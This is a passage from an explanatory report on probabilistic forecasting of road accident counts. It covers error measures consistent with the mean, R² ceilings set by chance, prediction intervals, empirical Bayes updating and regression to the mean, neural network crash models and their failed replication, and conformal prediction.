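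Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast must either tell forecasters the error measure beforehand or ask for a particular summary of their predictive distributions, such as the mean. Knowing the measure lets forecasters work out the best number for it from those distributions. Anyone who asks for a summary must use a measure consistent with it, meaning that a forecaster who reports that summary can expect a score at least as good as from any other number. In his view, asking for "the best prediction" and picking a measure afterwards is not meaningful.

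For some summaries, no error measure that scores a single predicted number can reliably reward an honest forecast. Gneiting proves this for the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases, which banks use to describe their risk. The same problem would arise if a road authority asked for the average count in the worst 5% of years.

Accident models report expected counts, which are means, so the measure should be consistent with the mean. Squared error is not the only choice. Gneiting shows that, under mild conditions, the consistent measures all have the form

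penalty = φ(count) − φ(prediction) − φ′(prediction) × (count − prediction)

where φ is any convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) and φ′ is its slope. Taking φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Taking φ(x) = x ln x gives

count × ln(count / prediction) − count + prediction

which is half of the Poisson deviance, the measure of misfit that Reurings and Janssen used on the roads around The Hague. It gives more weight than squared error to a miss of a given size where the expected count is low. It also disposes of the all-zero forecast, whose penalty becomes infinite as soon as one accident happens.

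Kolassa (2020) made a similar case in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on a large forecasting competition. He argues that each error measure has its own best one-number summary of the predictive distribution, so a forecaster judged by several measures needs to submit several forecasts. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, report his further point that it makes no sense to fit a model by squared error if the forecasts will be ranked by absolute error. Gneiting is a little more permissive and accepts several measures for one forecast as long as all of them are consistent with the same summary.

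*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) restates Kolassa's argument with a worked example that also fits the invented junction. The example uses a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, which is exactly how long-run averages vary among the junctions in the negative binomial column. The best single number for that distribution is 2 under squared error, 1.68 under absolute error and 0.69 under percentage error. A forecaster who knew the full distribution could correctly give any of the three, depending on the error measure.

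The same commentary points out that only means can safely be added up. An authority that wants a total for its network will usually sum the predictions for its junctions. The median count at each of the 1,000 quiet junctions is 0, so the medians sum to 0, but the median of the total is 500.

### What would a perfect model score?

Even a measure that ranks forecasts correctly gives a number that is hard to interpret alone. The mean squared error of the perfect forecast for the quiet junctions was 0.50, and no forecast could have expected less. Researchers often convert squared error into R², the share of the variance in the counts that a model explains:

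R² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the counts

An R² of 1 means that every prediction matches its count exactly, and predicting the overall average everywhere gives 0. When counts are small, a model that captures everything predictable can still have an R² of 0.5, though many readers take that value to mean that the model has missed half of what it could have captured.

The reason is that the variance of the counts across sites has two parts, as in the negative binomial formula. A 1997 road safety report from the OECD calls them systematic and random. The systematic part is the variance of the true means. The random part is the chance variation around them, which for Poisson counts equals the average count. A model that knew every true mean would explain all of the systematic part and none of the random part. Its R² would be

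highest possible R² = variance of true means / (variance of true means + average count)

Among the junctions in the negative binomial column, the true means average 2 and have a variance of 2. Predicting every true mean exactly, including the effect of hidden hedges, would give an R² of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. A model with an R² of 0.45 therefore explains 90% of the variance that any model could explain, even though 0.45 sounds mediocre.

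The ceiling depends heavily on the length of the counting period. If each junction's long-run average stays the same, counting over T years multiplies the average count by T and the variance of the true means by T², and the ceiling becomes T/(T + 1).

| Period of each count | Average count | R² of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.50 |
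| 5 years | 10 | 0.83 |
| 10 years | 20 | 0.91 |

The model and its information about the junctions are the same in every row, so a model with an R² of 0.80 on five-year counts is not necessarily better than one with an R² of 0.20 on quarterly counts.

An analyst can estimate the ceiling on R² from real data by subtracting the mean of the counts from their variance, which leaves the systematic part, and dividing the result by the variance. For Budapest, the systematic part is 1.99 − 0.66 = 1.33, so the ceiling is 1.33 / 1.99, or about 0.67. In the extreme case of London's daily homicides, a model that included the exact Saturday increase in the rate would still have an R² below 0.02.

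Fridstrøm's guide presents this as an advantage. For accidents, the Poisson distribution provides a benchmark for R², so an analyst can calculate how far a model is from it. Most fields have no such benchmark because nobody knows how much of the variation is explainable.

An R² above the ceiling suggests overfitting. According to the OECD report, the variation a model leaves unexplained should not be smaller than the Poisson amount. If it is, the model probably includes chance variation as if it were a real effect, and its R² will fall on new data. In a small sample, luck can also raise R² above the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling does not prove that a model contains the true causes, since two quite different sets of supposed causes could explain the counts equally well, according to the same report.

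### How much of the variation in accidents is chance?

Lasse Fridstrøm and four co-authors measured this in a 1995 study, which Fridstrøm (1999) reprinted in his dissertation, *Econometric models of road use, accidents, and road investment decisions*. They collected monthly accident counts for the counties or provinces of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, with data on traffic, weather, daylight, speed limits and changes in accident reporting. They used a generalised Poisson regression, which allows for overdispersion, to divide the variation in the counts into a part due to chance and parts due to each group of factors. Ordinary measures of fit would have treated chance variation as a failure of the model, so the researchers developed measures that allow for the random variation that would remain even if the model were perfect.

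Chance accounted for a major part of the variation where counts were small, as with fatal accidents in one county in one month. Exposure was the most important systematic factor. Together, chance and exposure accounted for 80% to 90% of the observed variation. The weather, daylight, speed limits, reporting and everything else accounted for only 10% to 20%. Injury accidents rose almost in proportion to exposure, while fatal accidents rose less than proportionally.

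A single junction has far fewer accidents than a county, so chance should normally account for a larger share of the variation in its counts. A model of yearly counts at junctions may perform as well as possible and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

Fridstrøm and colleagues also thought a very large fall in accidents might be unlikely without less traffic, because so much of the variation came from factors outside normal road safety work. The variance shares are weak support for this conclusion, because a factor can explain variation only if it varies. If all the counties had the same seat-belt law throughout the study, the law would explain none of the differences between them, however many lives it saved.

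### Judging errors by the size of the count

R² compares the model with a benchmark for the whole data set. Tichy and colleagues make a similar comparison for groups of forecasts of about the same size. They work for Blue Yonder, which sells sales forecasts to retailers and has filed patent applications on the method. They complain that forecasters measure their error without asking how low it could have been.

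How small the error can get depends mainly on the expected count. The table gives the lowest average absolute error that any forecaster could expect with Poisson counts, even if they knew the true mean.

| True mean | Lowest expected absolute error | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8% |

Tichy and colleagues rate a relative error of about 70% as excellent for a product that sells one item a day. An error of 20% is disappointing for a product that sells 100, because it is about two and a half times the lowest error achievable at that sales rate. Someone who compared the two percentages directly would try to improve the wrong forecast.

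They used public sales data from the M5 forecasting competition to test how badly such comparisons can mislead. They constructed 853,720 artificial predictions that matched the Poisson ideal equally well in every department, so a fair comparison should find no difference between departments. In one food department, with average sales of 2.45 items, the mean absolute error was 0.90, or 37% of average sales. In one hobby department, with average sales of 0.32, the error was 0.24, or 77%. The food forecasts therefore look worse by absolute error but better by error as a percentage of sales.

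One solution is to group the forecasts by predicted value and compare the error in each group with the Poisson minimum for that value. The groups must not depend on the observed count. Even if a model correctly predicts an average of 2 accidents a year, its prediction will be too low in every year with 3 or more, so looking only at those years would make the model seem to underestimate accidents.

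Forecasts can rarely reach the Poisson minimum, so Tichy and colleagues also define grades from "excellent" to "unacceptable", each of which allows some extra variance. For a prediction of 10, where the Poisson variance is 10, the variance is 18 for an "excellent" forecast and 136 for an "unacceptable" one. The extra variance grows with the predicted value raised to the power 1.5. They chose that exponent as a compromise between two standard assumptions and found that it fitted their data well. Each group receives a score from 0% to 100%, and the overall rating is the average of these scores, weighted by group size. Their main ratings use the ranked probability score, which extends absolute error from single numbers to whole distributions.

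On the competition data, a machine-learning model scored 66%, an average of the past 28 days by weekday scored 57%, and a forecast that repeated the previous day's sales scored 41%. Predicting the same number for every product scored 16%. The previous-day forecast's total was within 0.01% of actual sales, so it had almost no overall bias. Within the groups, its low predictions were generally too low and its high ones too high, but these errors cancelled in the total, as they did with the national road deaths.

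Tichy and colleagues rated their company's next-day forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, using more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day. Fresh food seemed much easier to forecast than non-food products, with a relative error of 37% compared with 75%. After they allowed for the size of the counts, fresh food scored 89% and non-food products 79%, both "excellent". Most of the apparent difference came from how fast the products sold.

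The vendor's commercial interest matters more for some of these findings than for others. Anyone can check the minimum errors from the Poisson formula, and the competition data are public. The high rating for the company's own product is harder to assess, because the company also set the grades and cleaned the data. It left out cases where the model predicted 20 or more sales of a product in a day and none sold, reasonably assuming that the shop had run out. It also left out predictions below 0.1, so the results do not cover the rarest sales.

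Road authorities would also need to choose the benchmark carefully. If the invented junction's long-run average is 2, a forecaster who knows that average can achieve an expected absolute error of 1.08 at best. A forecaster who knows only the junction's recorded features can do no better than the negative binomial figure of 1.5, or 75% of the mean. An error of 75% could therefore mean either that the model has used its data perfectly or that somebody should inspect the junction for something the data omit, such as the hedge.

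### What a point forecast can still do

Point forecasts can still be compared fairly if forecasters know that they must report the mean and are judged over many cases by squared error or another measure consistent for the mean. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub did the equivalent for the median. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, it told teams that it would use absolute error and that they should therefore submit the median of their predictive distribution.

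Squared error can also use the data efficiently. Suppose again that two Poisson models of the same junction predict 2 and 3 accidents a year. Squared error favours the lower prediction whenever the average count is below 2.5, while the likelihood ratio, which uses the full probabilities, favours it below about 2.47. Squared error is therefore almost as good as the likelihood ratio for choosing between these two means.

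The choice of measure matters less where distributions are roughly symmetrical, because the mean and the median then nearly coincide. This may explain why *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas, Spiliotis, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2021), a large empirical comparison, found only small differences in how the common measures ranked forecasting methods. That finding is no reassurance for sites that expect half an accident a year, because the median there is 0 and the two measures in the first table give opposite rankings.

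As a simple safeguard, anyone who has to use absolute error can also report the average error with its sign, as Kolassa (2016) recommends in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*. The all-zero forecast for the 1,000 quiet junctions would then show a bias of about −0.5 accidents per junction, and readers would be unlikely to mistake it for the better model.

Even with a matching error measure, a point forecast contains no information about spread, and asking for the median as well as the mean does not help. Kolassa's slides compare a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution that both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. The probability of more than three events is about 0.08% under the Poisson and 2.6% under the negative binomial.

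## How is a full set of probabilities for future accident counts built?

The negative binomial forecast for the invented junction already allows for chance and for hidden differences between junctions, such as an unrecorded hedge. But it treats the expected count of 2.0 as exact. That count could be wrong, because the analyst estimated the model's coefficients from a limited number of accidents and had to forecast next year's traffic. A full set of probabilities has to allow for both sources of error too.

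### How much each source adds

Suppose the expected count of 2.0 at the invented junction has a standard error of about 10%, and next year's traffic could differ from its forecast by about 10%. If the traffic exponent is 0.75, as it was for the major flow at Lord's junctions, a 10% error in traffic changes the expected count by about 7.5%. The table gives the variance from each source for this junction, and for the total over 1,000 junctions with the same recorded features and the same error in forecast traffic.

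| Source of spread | Variance, one junction | Variance, total of 1,000 junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, given the true averages | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Hidden differences between junctions (α = 0.5) | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Uncertain coefficients | 0.04 | 40,000 |
| Uncertain future traffic | 0.02 | 22,500 |
| *All sources* | *4.1* | *66,500* |
| *Standard deviation* | *2.0* | *258* |

Chance and hidden differences make up almost all of the variance at one junction, so a forecaster could ignore the other sources there. They make up only 6% of the variance of the total, because they are independent at each junction and largely cancel when the counts are added up. An error in a coefficient affects all 1,000 junctions in the same direction. A forecaster who left out the last two sources would give the total of 2,000 accidents a standard deviation of 63, when it should be 258. In a real network, the junctions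 have different features and share their errors only partly, so the true standard deviation would be somewhere between those two figures.

The table has no row for the error from a wrong model form, because no formula gives its size in advance. Two studies show how large it can be. *Bayesian Selection of Edge Spectral Modes for Crash Counts*, the study of Barcelona and Bogotá, assumes that doubling a road's length doubles its expected crash count. It does this by fixing the exponent on road length at one, and does not test that choice against the data. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of roads in Ohio, estimated the exponent at 0.69, so doubling a road's length raises its expected crash count by only about 61%.

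Another common assumption is that one α fits a whole network. *Cluster-weighted modeling for count data with excess zeros and mixed-type covariates* (2026) sorted 1,024 road segments into groups by their traffic, speed and length. In one group, serious accidents had a mean of 0.69 and a variance of 0.74, so a Poisson distribution would be adequate. In another, the mean was 1.55 and the variance 4.71. These figures give α values of about 0.1 and 1.3, although differences in traffic within the groups account for part of the gap. A single value between them would make the distribution too wide for the first group and too narrow for the second.

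### The expected count and next year's count need different intervals

A confidence interval for the expected count covers only uncertainty in the model's estimate. A prediction interval for next year's count also has to cover chance and differences the model doesn't capture. *Confidence and Prediction Intervals for Generalised Linear Accident Models* (Wood, 2005) shows how to calculate both in a spreadsheet. *Understanding Freeway Crashes through Data-Driven Solutions* (Ash, 2021) sets out the method in three steps. These steps require the estimated expected count μ, α, and the variance v of the estimated logarithm of μ. The analyst can calculate v from the standard errors and correlations of the model's coefficients.

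1. The 95% interval for the expected count runs from μ × exp(−1.96√v) to μ × exp(1.96√v).
2. The site's own long-run average has a variance of μ² × [α(1 + v) + v]. Its interval is μ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that variance, with zero in place of any negative lower limit.
3. The count has that same variance plus μ. Its interval runs from zero to μ plus √19 times the square root of the count's variance, rounded down to a whole number.

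The √19 comes from the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/(1 + k²) of any distribution's probability lies k or more standard deviations above the mean. Setting this fraction to 5% gives k² = 19. The limit therefore holds for any distribution with that variance, but it is usually much too high.

At the invented junction, a standard error of 10% makes v equal to 0.01. The 95% interval is 1.6 to 2.4 for the expected count, 0 to 4.8 for the junction's own average, and 0 to 10 for next year's count. An engineer who wants to know whether a year with 5 accidents is unusual needs the interval for next year's count. The interval for the expected count contains only one whole number, 2. Under the negative binomial distribution, only 19% of junctions like this one have exactly 2 accidents in a year, so judging by that interval would make about four out of five ordinary results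 look unusual.

If the analyst had records from a million junctions, the interval for the expected count would shrink almost to the single value 2.0, but the interval for next year's count would barely change.

Wood worked with the Poisson and negative binomial distributions. Ash, working with Zou, Lord and Wang, derived the same intervals for four other models, each of which replaces the gamma distribution for the hidden multiplier with a different distribution. The only change to the formulas is that the variance of the new distribution replaces α. Ash fitted all five models to collisions between vehicles and animals in Washington State. The table shows the results for a one-mile stretch of road over five years, with 120,000 vehicles a day, about the highest traffic in the data.

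| Model | Expected count, with 95% interval | Upper limit for the site's average | Upper limit for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 21.2 (11.6 to 39.0) | 82 | 157 |
| Poisson–inverse Gaussian | 20.3 (10.8 to 38.0) | 149 | 307 |
| Sichel | 21.5 (11.6 to 39.9) | 87 | 168 |
| Poisson–lognormal | 19.3 (11.9 to 31.3) | 109 | 219 |
| Poisson–Weibull | 18.0 (10.2 to 31.5) | 73 | 141 |

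The five expected counts are within 20% of one another, and their intervals overlap almost completely, but the upper limits for the count itself run from 141 to 307. The choice of model therefore matters much more than one would think from the point predictions alone. The upper limits differ mostly because of the hidden multiplier, whose estimated variance is 1.85 in the negative binomial model and about 9.4 in the Poisson–inverse Gaussian. Ash notes that the narrowest interval is not necessarily the best, since nobody knows the true averages.

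All five limits for the count are also higher than they need to be, because they rely on Chebyshev's inequality. If the negative binomial model is right, about 99% of counts would be at or below 157, and a limit of roughly 85 would be enough to cover 95%.

### Building the distribution by simulation

A computer can produce the whole distribution directly, without Chebyshev's inequality. The forecaster starts with a fitted model and repeats these steps many times:

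1. Draw a set of coefficients at random from the range that the data allow, usually a normal distribution around the estimates that respects their correlations. If future traffic is uncertain, draw a traffic figure too. Calculate the expected count.
2. Draw a hidden multiplier from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance α, and multiply the expected count by it. The result is one possible long-run average for this site.
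3. Draw a count from the Poisson distribution with that average, and record it.

One repetition for the invented junction might give an expected count of 2.1, a multiplier of 0.6, a site average of 1.26 and a count of 2. The next might give an expected count of 1.9, a multiplier of 1.8, a site average of 3.42 and a count of 5. After 10,000 repetitions, the share of recorded counts equal to 5 is the forecast probability of 5 accidents. A probability near 3.5% will be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and more repetitions will reduce that error.

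If the forecaster saves the result of every step, the same run gives all three of Wood's intervals. The middle 95% of the expected counts again runs from about 1.6 to 2.4. The site averages run from about 0.2 to 5.6, which is better than Wood's range of 0 to 4.8 because his relies on a symmetrical curve. The range from 0 to 6 contains about 96% of the counts, and the range from 0 to 10 contains 99.7%.

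Drawing the coefficients also avoids a mistake that is easy to make when they vary from site to site. Some accident models let traffic, for example, have a stronger effect at some sites than at others, and the analyst estimates an average effect and a spread. For a new site, it seems natural to use the average. But the formula is exponential, so sites with a stronger effect than average raise the expected count by more than sites with a weaker effect lower it. Xu, Zhou and Wong (2021), in *On random-parameter count models for out-of-sample crash prediction*, showed that using the averages always makes the prediction too low. They derived an approximate correction, which multiplies the prediction by

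1 + ½ × [σ₁² × (ln exposure)² + σ₂²x₂² + … + σᵤ²]

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the standard deviations of the coefficients between sites, and σᵤ is that of the remaining hidden effect on the logarithm of the count.

The correction was tested on 5,000 simulated sites with an average of 5.1 accidents. The model was fitted to nine tenths of the sites and used to predict the rest, ten times over. Predictions from the average coefficients were too low by 1.58 accidents per site, compared with 0.14 after the correction. As with the all-zero forecast, the predictions that were too low nevertheless had the lower mean absolute error, at 3.67 against 3.94 for the corrected ones. Root mean squared error was lower for the corrected predictions.

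Drawing whole-number counts in the last step matters as well. Forecasters often fit a normal curve instead and round the result. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, calculated how much accuracy this shortcut loses for many kinds of count series, and concluded that forecasters should avoid it. In their basic case, where each count depends partly on the previous one, the rounded forecast of the level that counts exceed 5% of the time was usually too high, which errs on the side of caution. For the levels that counts exceed 1% or 0.5% of the time, which matter to anyone worried about a very bad year, the forecast was more often too low. The problem shrank as the mean count grew, though slowly for the high levels.

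### What a site's own record adds

So far the forecast for the invented junction uses only its recorded features. The authority can improve the forecast if it also knows how many accidents happened there last year. *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (Hauer, 1990), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, describes two clues to how dangerous a place or driver is. One is its traits, which show what to expect from similar places or drivers. The other is its own accident record.

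One example is Mr. Smith, a 22-year-old Ontario driver who had no accidents in 1984. Ontario drivers averaged 0.0606 accidents each that year, 22-year-old drivers averaged 0.0840, and 22-year-old men averaged 0.1152. The estimate for Smith therefore almost doubles as the description of him gets more exact, although his driving hasn't changed. Married men tended to have fewer accidents, but Ontario's records did not include marital status, so the estimate could not account for it. Smith's own record of zero accidents is also informative, but it cannot mean that his risk was zero, because anyone who drives has some chance of an accident.

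The empirical Bayes method combines the two clues as a weighted average:

updated mean = w × model's expected count + (1 − w) × observed count

w = 1 / (1 + α × expected count)

The method is "Bayesian" because it revises an initial distribution using new data, and "empirical" because that distribution comes from the records of other sites. A smaller α means that sites with the same features are more alike, so the model's prediction gets more weight relative to the site's own record. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* gives the example of a rural road with an expected count of 4 crashes a year, 12 observed crashes and an α of 0.2. The model's prediction gets 56% of the weight, and the updated mean is about seven and a half.

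At the invented junction, w is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2), or one half. If the junction has five accidents in a year, its updated mean is 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5.

The update changes the whole distribution as well as the mean. Before the record came in, the junction's possible long-run averages followed a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a rate of 1. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate, and its variance is the shape divided by the square of the rate, so both were 2. The analyst adds the number of accidents to the shape and the number of years to the rate. The record of 5 accidents in 1 year therefore raises the shape to 7 and the rate to 2, giving a mean of 7/2 = 3.5 and a variance of 7/4 = 1.75. Next year's count also varies by Poisson chance around the long-run average, so it follows a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 3.5 + 1.75 = 5.25.

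| Accidents next year | Forecast from features alone | Forecast after a year with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 5.9% |
| 1 or 2 | 43.8% | 31.9% |
| 3 or 4 | 20.3% | 33.4% |
| 5 or 6 | 7.4% | 18.5% |
| 7 or more | 3.5% | 10.4% |

The record slightly reduced the uncertainty about the junction's own average, whose variance fell from 2 to 1.75. But the variance of the forecast rose from 4 to 5.25, because a higher average brings more chance variation. A forecaster who treated 3.5 as the exact average and used a Poisson distribution would get a variance of only 3.5.

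A longer record would count for more. Fifteen accidents in three years is also five a year, but the updated mean would be 4.25.

### Regression to the mean

After a year with 5 accidents, the forecast is 3.5, a fall of 30%, even if nothing at the junction is changed. This is called regression to the mean. Five accidents could be a normal year at a very dangerous junction or a bad year at a fairly ordinary one. Ordinary junctions are much more common, so on average some of the five accidents were due to bad luck, which usually won't be repeated.

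Suppose an authority has 1,000 junctions like this one. In one year, about 109 of them have five or more accidents, with 688 accidents between them. The authority puts up new signs at these 109 junctions, but the signs have no effect. The expected total at the same junctions the next year is about 453, a fall of 34%. Someone who compared only these two totals could conclude that the signs had prevented more than 230 accidents. At the 250 junctions with no accidents in the first year, the expected total in the second is about 250, and the expected total for the whole network is still 2,000.

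A fair evaluation would compare the 109 junctions with their updated forecast of 453. If 450 accidents happened, the signs probably had little effect.

How far a junction's forecast regresses toward the mean depends on α. If all 1,000 junctions had the same average of 2 accidents a year, a year with five accidents at one of them would be due to chance alone, and the forecast for its next year would be 2.

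A weakness of the method is that the analyst has to decide which sites are similar, and Hauer accepts that this always involves judgement. An older approach estimated the mean and variance from a large group of nearly identical sites, but such groups often did not exist. Hauer proposed using a regression model to estimate both instead, with the variance based on how widely the counts scatter around the model's predictions.

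The update also assumes that the site's average stayed constant over the years of the record. Hauer remarks that this convenient assumption "lacks the virtue of being sensible", because drivers age and traffic changes. A long record reduces the effect of chance, but the junction may have changed since the earlier years. Lord's lecture *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021) adds that analysts usually fit the model to the same sites whose averages they then update, so they use each count twice. This should matter little when the junction is one of hundreds, but more in a small data set.

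### A crash model for all of Ohio

*Beyond Empirical Bayes* describes a model that treats more of these quantities as uncertain. It lists five ways the usual method leaves out uncertainty: the analyst treats the estimated coefficients as exact, uses one overdispersion value for each type of road, treats the traffic as known, fixes the traffic exponent when fitting the equation, and reports a single number at the end. Analysts report a single number mostly out of habit, since the method can give a probability for every count, as the update above did.

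The new model estimates all of these quantities together and produces a distribution for each. It is hierarchical, meaning that each of seven road classes has its own coefficients, but estimates for a class with little data also draw on data from the other classes. The data cover 408,304 road segments in Ohio and 2.9 million crashes from 2013 to 2025.

Only 31% of the segments had a measured traffic volume. The researchers compared two ways of handling the missing volumes on simulated data, where the true traffic exponent was 0.70. Estimating traffic and crashes together, so that a road's crash count also helped to indicate how busy it was, gave 0.701. Estimating the missing volumes first and then fitting the crash model to them gave 0.39, with a stated uncertainty too small to include the true value. Errors in the estimated volumes had made traffic seem less important than it was.

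They then checked the model by comparing crash counts simulated from it with the real ones. Their first version had a single traffic exponent and an exponent of one for road length. It matched the averages for each road class, but on the busiest roads and the longest segments it predicted 1.4 to 1.6 times as many crashes as had happened. Simulations alone would not have revealed this error, because they would all have used the same wrong equation.

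Letting the traffic exponent differ between road classes and estimating the length exponent removed most of the problem. The traffic exponents were between 0.49 and 0.70. Predictions for rural segments of medium length were still 20% to 30% too high, perhaps because the data didn't include junction density or access control.

The results also show regression to the mean across a whole state. The spread in raw crash rates per mile driven was 4 to 23 times as wide on roads with little traffic as on the roads with the most traffic, depending on the road class. The model's estimates for quiet roads were much closer together than the raw rates, because a few crashes on a quiet road are weak evidence that it is dangerous.

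The full model was too large to compute, so the researchers fitted it to 120,468 segments. They kept every segment with measured traffic and at least one crash, but only 10,000 segments without crashes. Crash-free roads make up about 8% of this sample, compared with about 22% of all segments with measured traffic, and the model's equations don't correct for the difference. This could make quiet roads look more dangerous than they are. The researchers have also shown only that the model describes past crashes well, not yet that it forecasts new ones. They left fitting it to the early years and testing it on the late ones to later work.

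They recommend the simpler method where traffic data are good, roads within a class are similar, and a single number is enough. An engineer can apply this method in a spreadsheet.

### Neural networks that output distributions

Neural networks can also produce a distribution for each road. Two studies from 2023 did this with graph neural networks, which treat roads as linked points so that the forecast for one road can use data from its neighbours. The neural network outputs the distribution's parameters, and the forecaster uses them to calculate the probability of each accident count.

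*Uncertainty Quantification in the Road-level Traffic Risk Prediction* (Gao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) used a zero-inflated negative binomial distribution for 5,659 road segments in the London borough of Lambeth. "Zero-inflated" means the outcome is zero with some extra probability and otherwise follows the usual distribution. The 20% of segments with the highest predicted risk, after filtering for uncertainty, included about 62% of the accident locations in the longer forecasts.

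*Uncertainty-Aware Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks for Road-Level Traffic Crash Prediction* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the negative binomial with a Tweedie distribution, which adds up the severities of a Poisson number of crashes, each drawn from a gamma distribution. For each road and day, the network outputs four parameters: π, the mean, the dispersion, and an index that controls the shape. The team trained it on 2019 data from Lambeth, Tower Hamlets and Westminster and forecast 14 days ahead.

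Both studies predict a daily risk score that combines the number of accidents with their severity, rather than a count of accidents. In the Tweedie study, a slight injury crash scores 1, a serious one 2 and a fatal one 3, so a score of 3 could mean one fatal crash or three slight ones. The Tweedie distribution also gives probability to scores that cannot occur, such as 1.4.

In Lambeth, the reported intervals contained 99.0% of the outcomes and had an average width of only 0.02. An interval containing only zero for every road and day would have done nearly as well, because 96.7% of the scores in the data were zero.

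*Bayesian Selection of Edge Spectral Modes for Crash Counts* points out that the many zeros do not by themselves justify the extra parameter π. On the Budapest roads that Mekonnen and colleagues studied, for example, far more stretches had no accidents than a Poisson distribution predicts. But a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance as their data would put about 70% of the stretches at zero, more than the 66.3% they found.

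A newer test is much less favourable to the networks. Patel (2026), in *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction*, rebuilt the Tweedie team's dataset for the same three boroughs with data from 2021 to 2024 and compared several ways of ranking roads by risk. Patel scored each ranking by the share of each day's crashes that fell on the 20% of roads ranked most dangerous.

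| Ranking method | Share of crashes on the top 20% of roads |
|---|---|
| Number of past crashes, about 8 years | 83.9% |
| Empirical Bayes | 83.8% |
| Number of past crashes, 5 years at most | 81.0% |
| Patel's own network | 80.1% |
| The 2023 network design | 66.6% |

A simple count of past crashes beat the 2023 design in all 18 test periods. The design's results also depended heavily on the random numbers used to start its training, varying by up to 35.7 percentage points in one borough. The original study also compared its network with a historical average, but that average used only a single year of data. In Patel's data, the simple count's score rose from 22.7% to 83.9% as the record got longer, which could explain most of the network's apparent advantage. In Delaware, a longer record raised the score much less, from 87.8% to 93.0%, so the London figure is not a general rule.

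Patel tested rankings, and a method can rank roads correctly without giving accurate probabilities. It could, for example, give every road twice its true chance of a crash. The result undermines the case for the 2023 design, but it leaves open whether a neural network could give better probabilities than a negative binomial model with a long accident record.

*Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (2025) moved further from counts by training a network to output a distribution for a risk score between 0 and 1. The network found 17% to 23% more high-risk locations than earlier models did, but it cannot give the probability of three accidents in a year.

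### What conformal prediction guarantees

All the methods so far depend on the model being roughly right, but conformal prediction gives a range whose guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a model to some junctions and sets aside others, say 999, to measure its errors. The analyst then sorts the 999 errors by size and takes the 950th smallest. The range for a new junction is the model's prediction plus or minus that error, and it will contain the new count with at least 95% probability.

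*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any distribution of counts, as long as the junctions are exchangeable. This means that the new junction could equally well have been any of the 999. Ranges built from a bad model still contain the true count 95% of the time, but they are wider.

However, the 95% is an average over all junctions. Suppose 90% of the junctions average 0.5 accidents a year, the other 10% average 10, and a model predicts both means perfectly. With Poisson counts, a range of plus or minus 2.5 around the prediction contains about 96% of all counts, so it meets the guarantee. But it contains 99.8% of the counts at the quiet junctions and only 57% at the busy ones, where most of the accidents happen.

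Calibrating the range separately for quiet and busy junctions would solve this problem. But no method can do the same for every possible combination of features. *Flexible Conformal Highest Predictive Conditional Density Sets* (2024) cites a proof that, for continuous outcomes, guaranteeing this without further assumptions would require ranges of infinite average length. Smaller groups also leave fewer errors to calibrate with, which makes the result less reliable.

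The guarantee is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so the true coverage from any one set of data may be higher or lower, as *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) explains. With 99 junctions set aside and no tied errors, a nominal 95% range could easily have true coverage anywhere from 90% to 98%. With 999, the true coverage would usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%.

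*Classification-Powered Conformal Inference for Zero-inflated Outcomes* (2026) notes that standard conformal ranges can be unnecessarily wide when events are so rare that most outcomes are zero, and proposes a method that produces narrower ones.

Exchangeability may be the hardest condition for road authorities to meet, because next year's traffic may differ from traffic in the calibration years, and junctions in another city may differ from local ones. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in crashes, stresses that the guarantee applies only to the outcome used in calibration and does not extend to a new area without data. A range calibrated on accidents in police records therefore has no guarantee of covering unreported accidents.

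The condition also fails when junctions are chosen for their bad records, and these are the junctions an authority is most likely to ask about. Across all junctions like the invented junction, the range from 0 to 6 contains 96% of next year's counts. Among those that had five accidents last year, it contains only 90%, because their averages tend to be higher.

Standard conformal prediction also gives no probabilities for individual counts, inside or outside its range. An authority that wants to know the chance of seven or more accidents still needs a predictive distribution.

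## How are those probabilities checked against what happened?

A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible count, but only one count happens. If a model gives the invented junction a 3.5% chance of seven or more accidents and seven happen, nobody can tell from that junction alone whether 3.5% was right. The analyst needs many forecasts, all made without the counts used to test them, to see whether events given a 3.5% chance happen about 3.5% of the time.

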